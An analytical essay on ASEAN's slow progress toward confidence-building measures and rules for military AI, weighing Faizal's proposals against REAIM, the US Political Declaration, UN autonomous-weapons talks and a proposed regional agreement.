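Faizal timed his August paper for the next meetings of ASEAN's defence ministers. They met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025, and the ADMM-Plus met there the next day. Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, had said the meetings would adopt a joint statement on AI in defence, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025). But in their Kuala Lumpur declaration, the ministers only welcomed the statement they had adopted in February.

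ASEAN's defence ministers did more on related subjects. They adopted a roadmap for the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, one of the bodies that Faizal thinks should monitor AI. They also adopted a paper on protecting undersea infrastructure, which Brunei, Singapore and Thailand had sponsored, according to MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace and Adopt New Cooperation* (2025). They commended confidence-building measures including the hotline and a code for unplanned encounters at sea, but none specific to AI or drones.

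In the joint statement of the wider forum, the ADMM-Plus (2025), the ministers praised the Experts' Working Groups and promised more practical cooperation but did not mention AI. This is a problem for Faizal's plan, which relies on groups that ASEAN shares with its eight partners.

The region's army chiefs came closest to his idea of non-combat uses. In November 2025, a joint statement from their multilateral meeting linked AI with more efficient and accurate disaster relief (ACAMM, 2025). The chiefs also agreed to strengthen coordination through digital technologies and a first combined field exercise of three Experts' Working Groups in 2026. In May 2026, the defence ministers discussed another opportunity, Indonesia's Exercise Trident Resolve. According to The Star's *Asean defence ministers push for greater military cooperation at Singapore's Shangri-La dialogue* (2026), the exercise would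 involve ADMM-Plus countries that September. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the 2026 exercises.

ASEAN has made less visible progress on links with civilian bodies. In ASEAN's joint statement on its political-security plan (2025), the defence ministers promised to use technology to support work across all three ASEAN communities, but they did not mention AI or the working group that governs it. In June 2026, Faizal was still asking for cooperation between civilian and military cyber teams. He described the regional emergency response team as "strictly civilian" and the defence ministers' information channels as "strictly military", and attributed the gap to a lack of trust and different definitions of cyberspace. In April 2026, the defence ministers' cyber centre had held its first workshop on cyber norms for ASEAN militaries with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament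 Research.

None of the texts that the ministers adopted in Kuala Lumpur include his three confidence-building measures. Some of ASEAN's actions resemble his proposals, but the February statement is enough to explain the resemblance, since he and the officials were both working from it.

His warning that a one-year term as chair is too short for much progress on AI has proved fairly accurate. In December 2025 the Philippines, Malaysia's successor as chair, named AI among the key areas of its defence programme, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025). But little on AI had emerged publicly by the end of the October 2026 meetings in Cebu. AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) described an exchange of views on geopolitics and a call for practical cooperation but did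 not mention AI.

Some of the technology in his maritime example may reach the region through the United States. When Hegseth proposed his defence framework in October 2026, he also called for stronger maritime awareness and naval coordination in the region, according to CNA's *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit* (2026). If American software arrives before ASEAN has agreed on any notice or oversight, navies will act on its predictions without the measures Faizal wants. ASEAN and China plan to hold their second joint maritime exercise in 2027, when Singapore chairs ASEAN. Singapore could use the exercise to try one of those measures, by having participants notify one another of every drone they launch.

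## Whether the region's states would accept limits

In May 2025, three months before he proposed confidence-building measures on drones and human oversight, Faizal told Free Malaysia Today that ASEAN's members might add guidelines on AI to their military modernisation plans, but that it was uncertain whether they would accept restrictions on their strategic options in the South China Sea. He said that rules work better when the parties to a dispute trust one another, and that the long talks on a Code of Conduct gave more cause for pessimism than optimism.

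The Code of Conduct is a proposed agreement between ASEAN and China on behaviour in the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam. By May 2025, after more than two decades of negotiations, the two sides still disagreed about the code's legal obligations, which waters it should cover and how to enforce it. An agreement on military AI in the same waters would face the same disagreements. It would also be harder to check, because a coastguard can see that a ship has crossed a boundary but not whether the drone on its deck needs an officer's permission to fire.

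Faizal's doubt is hard to reconcile with his proposal for a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight, since a minimum that ruled nothing out would be pointless. He hasn't explained how the two fit together. Perhaps governments would accept a minimum if it were voluntary rather than binding.

Others have proposed more ambitious routes, through global pledges or international rules on autonomous weapons. Faizal's two 2025 papers discuss neither of the main global pledges, REAIM and the Political Declaration, and his RSIS publication list up to July 2026 has no title on either. His colleague Raska discussed both in an RSIS commentary, *Israeli Forces Display Power of AI, but it is a Double-edged Sword* (2024). Raska suggested that Israel relies on its own internal guidelines because it may feel that international norms would limit its capabilities. Faizal has a similar doubt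 about the claimants in the South China Sea.

### REAIM and the Political Declaration

The Dutch government held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Some 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Manoj Harjani, who coordinates research on military transformation at RSIS, explains in *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the founders wanted a broader discussion than the UN's, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons. The broader scope suits Southeast Asia because a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave out the decision-support systems that Singapore is now introducing.

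Each summit has produced a non-binding document. The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) invited states to write national strategies for military AI and to share what they learn. It warned that militaries may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing. It also asked for human oversight that accounts for people's limited time and capacity. A commander who has seconds to approve a strike faces those limits.

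The Blueprint for Action, from the Seoul summit of September 2024, is more specific. The text, published in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), lists AI-enabled weapons, decision support and information operations among the uses that deserve particular attention. It encourages legal reviews and confidence-building measures, and calls for human control over actions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the Pathways to Action. Dawn reported that this document covers chains of command, risk assessments and testing, and asks states to share information on national oversight where their security allows.

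The United States launched its Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) describes ten measures to guide the development and use of military AI. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, endorsing states also pledge to keep discussing how they use the technology and to refine the measures or add new ones.

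Singapore has done more for these pledges than any other ASEAN member. In February 2024 it hosted REAIM's consultations for Asia, which drew 15 countries, including China, India and fellow ASEAN members, and it co-hosted the Seoul summit. In *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2024), its defence minister at the time argued that consensus and regulation would work much better if they came early, especially for military AI, where a failure could be catastrophic. He recalled that governments had left social media alone until companies had built their businesses on mass use with few safeguards, and then found the problems very hard to fix.

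Few of Singapore's neighbours have followed it. The table shows the endorsements for each text. Those for the latest summit come from the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Text | States endorsing | ASEAN members | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | 57 | Includes Singapore | Yes | Yes | Ng; Raska |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | 61 | Brunei, Philippines, Singapore | Yes | No | The Readable; Harjani |
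| Pathways to Action, 2026 | 45 | Philippines, Singapore | No | No | Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Political Declaration, as of November 2023 | 46, with the United States | Singapore | Yes | No | U.S. State Department |

Of the governments with claims in the South China Sea, only the Philippines has endorsed the 2026 Pathways to Action. Brunei endorsed the earlier Blueprint but not the Pathways. Faizal wants to run exercises through the ADMM-Plus, and five of its nineteen members have endorsed the Pathways: Australia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.

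Faizal's colleagues Harjani and Liu (2026) think REAIM is in difficulty but still worth having. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, they note that 85 states attended the third summit but only 40 had endorsed its document three weeks later. They blame momentum lost through a delay, as well as worsening relations between China and the United States and between the United States and Europe. An expert commission set up after the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, but the document included none of these. Harjani and Liu still believe that middle powers could sustain REAIM without the superpowers, noting that the Netherlands and South Korea started it.

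Kenya has since agreed to host a fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. In his July 2026 paper for RSIS, Harjani advises Kenya not to make another document the main aim. He prefers working groups that write guidelines on specific problems, a permanent platform for talking to companies, and regional consultations that also build expertise.

The idea of working groups comes from the Political Declaration, whose history shows how much such a pledge can depend on its sponsor. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that endorsing states planned three groups in March 2024. By October, close to 60 countries backed the pledge, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024). Harjani writes that all efforts to advance the declaration paused after the American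 administration changed in January 2025.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Liu (2025) argues in *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate* that the region's governments should join these talks out of self-interest, because the definition of an autonomous weapon could cover equipment they already own.

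Liu thinks the UN expert group's working definition of May 2025 could cover the Palma, an automatic gun and missile system that defends Vietnamese frigates, and systems that protect tanks from incoming missiles. It could also cover the loitering munitions that interest Indonesia and Malaysia. A government that stays away from the group's talks leaves the definition to others, including the big arms manufacturers.

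When Liu wrote, Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore were the region's only full parties to the convention. Vietnam, whose frigates carry the Palma, had signed the convention but not ratified it, so it had no vote on whether the rules would cover the Palma.

The members that do take part disagree about how far to go. The Philippines supports a legally binding instrument, though it did not join a Brazilian statement in September 2025 calling for negotiations on one. Singapore joined Australia, Britain, Canada and others in backing a more cautious statement about considering the next steps. Thailand, which attends as an observer, joined the call for negotiations.

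Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, wants ASEAN to write rules of its own. In the Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI* (2025), he proposes a narrow agreement for a limited period, modelled on the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Southeast Asia. It would have four main elements:

- a ban on systems that select and strike human targets without further oversight
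- a human veto over any lethal action
- notice of tests, and a hotline for incidents
- a pause of at least three to five years on the riskiest deployments

His best argument is that a small state that has set no limits of its own could end up with a foreign military's rules of engagement. ASEAN's militaries will probably trail the stronger powers in military AI for years, so they will import it, along with software and training that reflect the supplier's ideas about when to use force. Those ideas may suit an open battlefield far better than a crowded strait where fishing boats, coastguards and militia vessels mix. Ngô also points out that ASEAN's foreign ministers expressed concern about autonomous weapons in July 2025, which gives diplomats a text to build on.

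At global talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the convention's parties agreed to develop rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted the rules to be legally binding, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed this. The agreement does not settle whether they will be. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. All 128 parties must consent to whatever the experts draft. Some observers already suggest that willing states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere.

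### Trust and rules

Faizal is surely right that rules work better with trust, but that doesn't mean states must trust each other before they can agree on any. In 2016, with the Code of Conduct still far from complete, ASEAN and China agreed to apply the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and manoeuvres for naval ships that meet unexpectedly, in the South China Sea. They did not first have to settle who owned a reef, and each captain could see whether the other was following the procedure. But the agreement did not cover coastguards, whose ships have been involved in many of the worst confrontations since.

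A suspicious neighbour can check some promises about AI in the same way. If a navy has promised advance notice of drone patrols, an unannounced drone shows that it broke its promise. Ngô's notice of tests and his hotline would need little trust for similar reasons. His human veto would need a great deal of trust, because the same aircraft can fly with or without it and a software update could remove it overnight. Faizal's doubt therefore counts most strongly against the veto, which is the central part of Ngô's agreement, but it also counts against Faizal's own minimum of human oversight.

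Distrust can even create a demand for rules. Thailand called for negotiations on autonomous weapons the same year it fought Cambodia in a conflict where armed drones did damage. Liu takes this as a sign of concern about increasingly autonomous weapons. But Thailand gives up little by calling for talks while there is no text to sign.

The border between Thailand and Cambodia also gives some idea of what a binding rule can achieve between hostile neighbours. Both countries belong to the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new ones, and Cambodia denied it. The ban gave Thailand a legal standard to appeal to, though it didn't keep the peace, and Thai soldiers could dig up mines and show them to other governments. A claim that a drone had fired without anyone's permission would be much harder to prove, since the evidence would be in the other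 side's computers.

### A regional or a global forum

Harjani argues for working regionally. REAIM's regional consultations let smaller and poorer countries reconsider their positions, and he thinks governments may be more willing to fund a regional effort than a global body they barely influence. ASEAN's record supports him in one respect, since all ten of its members at the time accepted the defence ministers' joint statement of February 2025, while only three had endorsed the Blueprint.

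Yet the ministers seem to have taken some of their text from the global talks. Their firmest line, that accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines, appears almost word for word in the Blueprint, as do their phrase about human judgement and control over the use of force and most of the dangers they list. The ministers may not have copied the line about accountability from the Blueprint, because UN experts had agreed on similar wording in 2019. But seven governments that had not endorsed the Blueprint accepted some of its main language once it came to them as an ASEAN document. Global forums can draft wording that ASEAN then makes acceptable to its members.

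An agreement among ASEAN's members alone would not bind China. If Vietnam and the Philippines paused their riskiest autonomous weapons for five years, they would give up an option that China, which has the strongest navy in the dispute, would keep. Ngô would invite outside powers to respect the rules, but the precedent is discouraging. For decades after ASEAN signed its nuclear treaty in 1995, none of the five recognised nuclear powers signed the protocol meant for them. He would also depart from ASEAN's habit of consensus by letting the agreement take effect after a set number of ratifications, so that one reluctant member could not block it. But a coalition without the main claimants would do little in the waters that worry him most.

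Much would depend on how a limit is worded. A ban on striking "human targets" might leave a navy free to attack unmanned boats and incoming missiles, so Vietnam could keep its Palma. It is less clear whether a crewed ship would count as a human target, which may be the question that matters most to an admiral in a maritime dispute.

The UN talks in Geneva have the opposite weakness, because they include China, Russia and the United States, and any of the three can block an agreement. The talks also cover too little for Faizal's purposes, since they don't deal with deepfakes or with software that misjudges a fishing boat. The ADMM-Plus has the membership he needs, including the same three powers. It could discuss all these issues, and its exercises would give officers something practical to examine, but its ministers have so far said nothing jointly about AI.

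### Whether pledges change conduct

There is little evidence that non-binding texts affect what militaries do. Neither Harjani nor Liu names a weapon that a government cancelled, delayed or redesigned because of a REAIM document. Harjani complained in 2025 that the Blueprint came with no guidance on implementation, no institution to carry it out and no money. Few countries have the capacity to carry out even the legal reviews of new weapons that it calls for, and Harjani expects ASEAN's preference for non-interference to make those reviews harder still.

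Singapore has endorsed every one of these texts and tells its forces to keep humans involved. But *Dr Ng* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, quotes the minister as saying that Singapore endorsed the Blueprint because it was "aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint". The endorsement therefore seems to reflect existing policy more than it changed policy. A government that changed its plans after signing would be stronger evidence that the region's states would accept limits.

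Support has also proved easy to withdraw. The United States endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 but declined to endorse the third. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the 2026 process, told Dawn that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Their reluctance suggests that at least some governments expect others to hold them to what they sign, since a government that thought these documents were meaningless would have no reason to refuse one.

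Faizal's measures are also voluntary and have no better record, since nobody has tried them. Their advantage is that ASEAN already has groups that hold exercises, whereas REAIM has had to find a new host for each summit. The Blueprint encourages exercises and confidence-building measures, and Harjani wants regional organisations to put it into practice, with Singapore in the lead. A maritime exercise of the kind Faizal describes would be one way to do so, though he doesn't present it that way. It could also produce some of the missing evidence if the organisers recorded how often navies gave the promised notice and whether the crews who received it reacted differently to an approaching drone.
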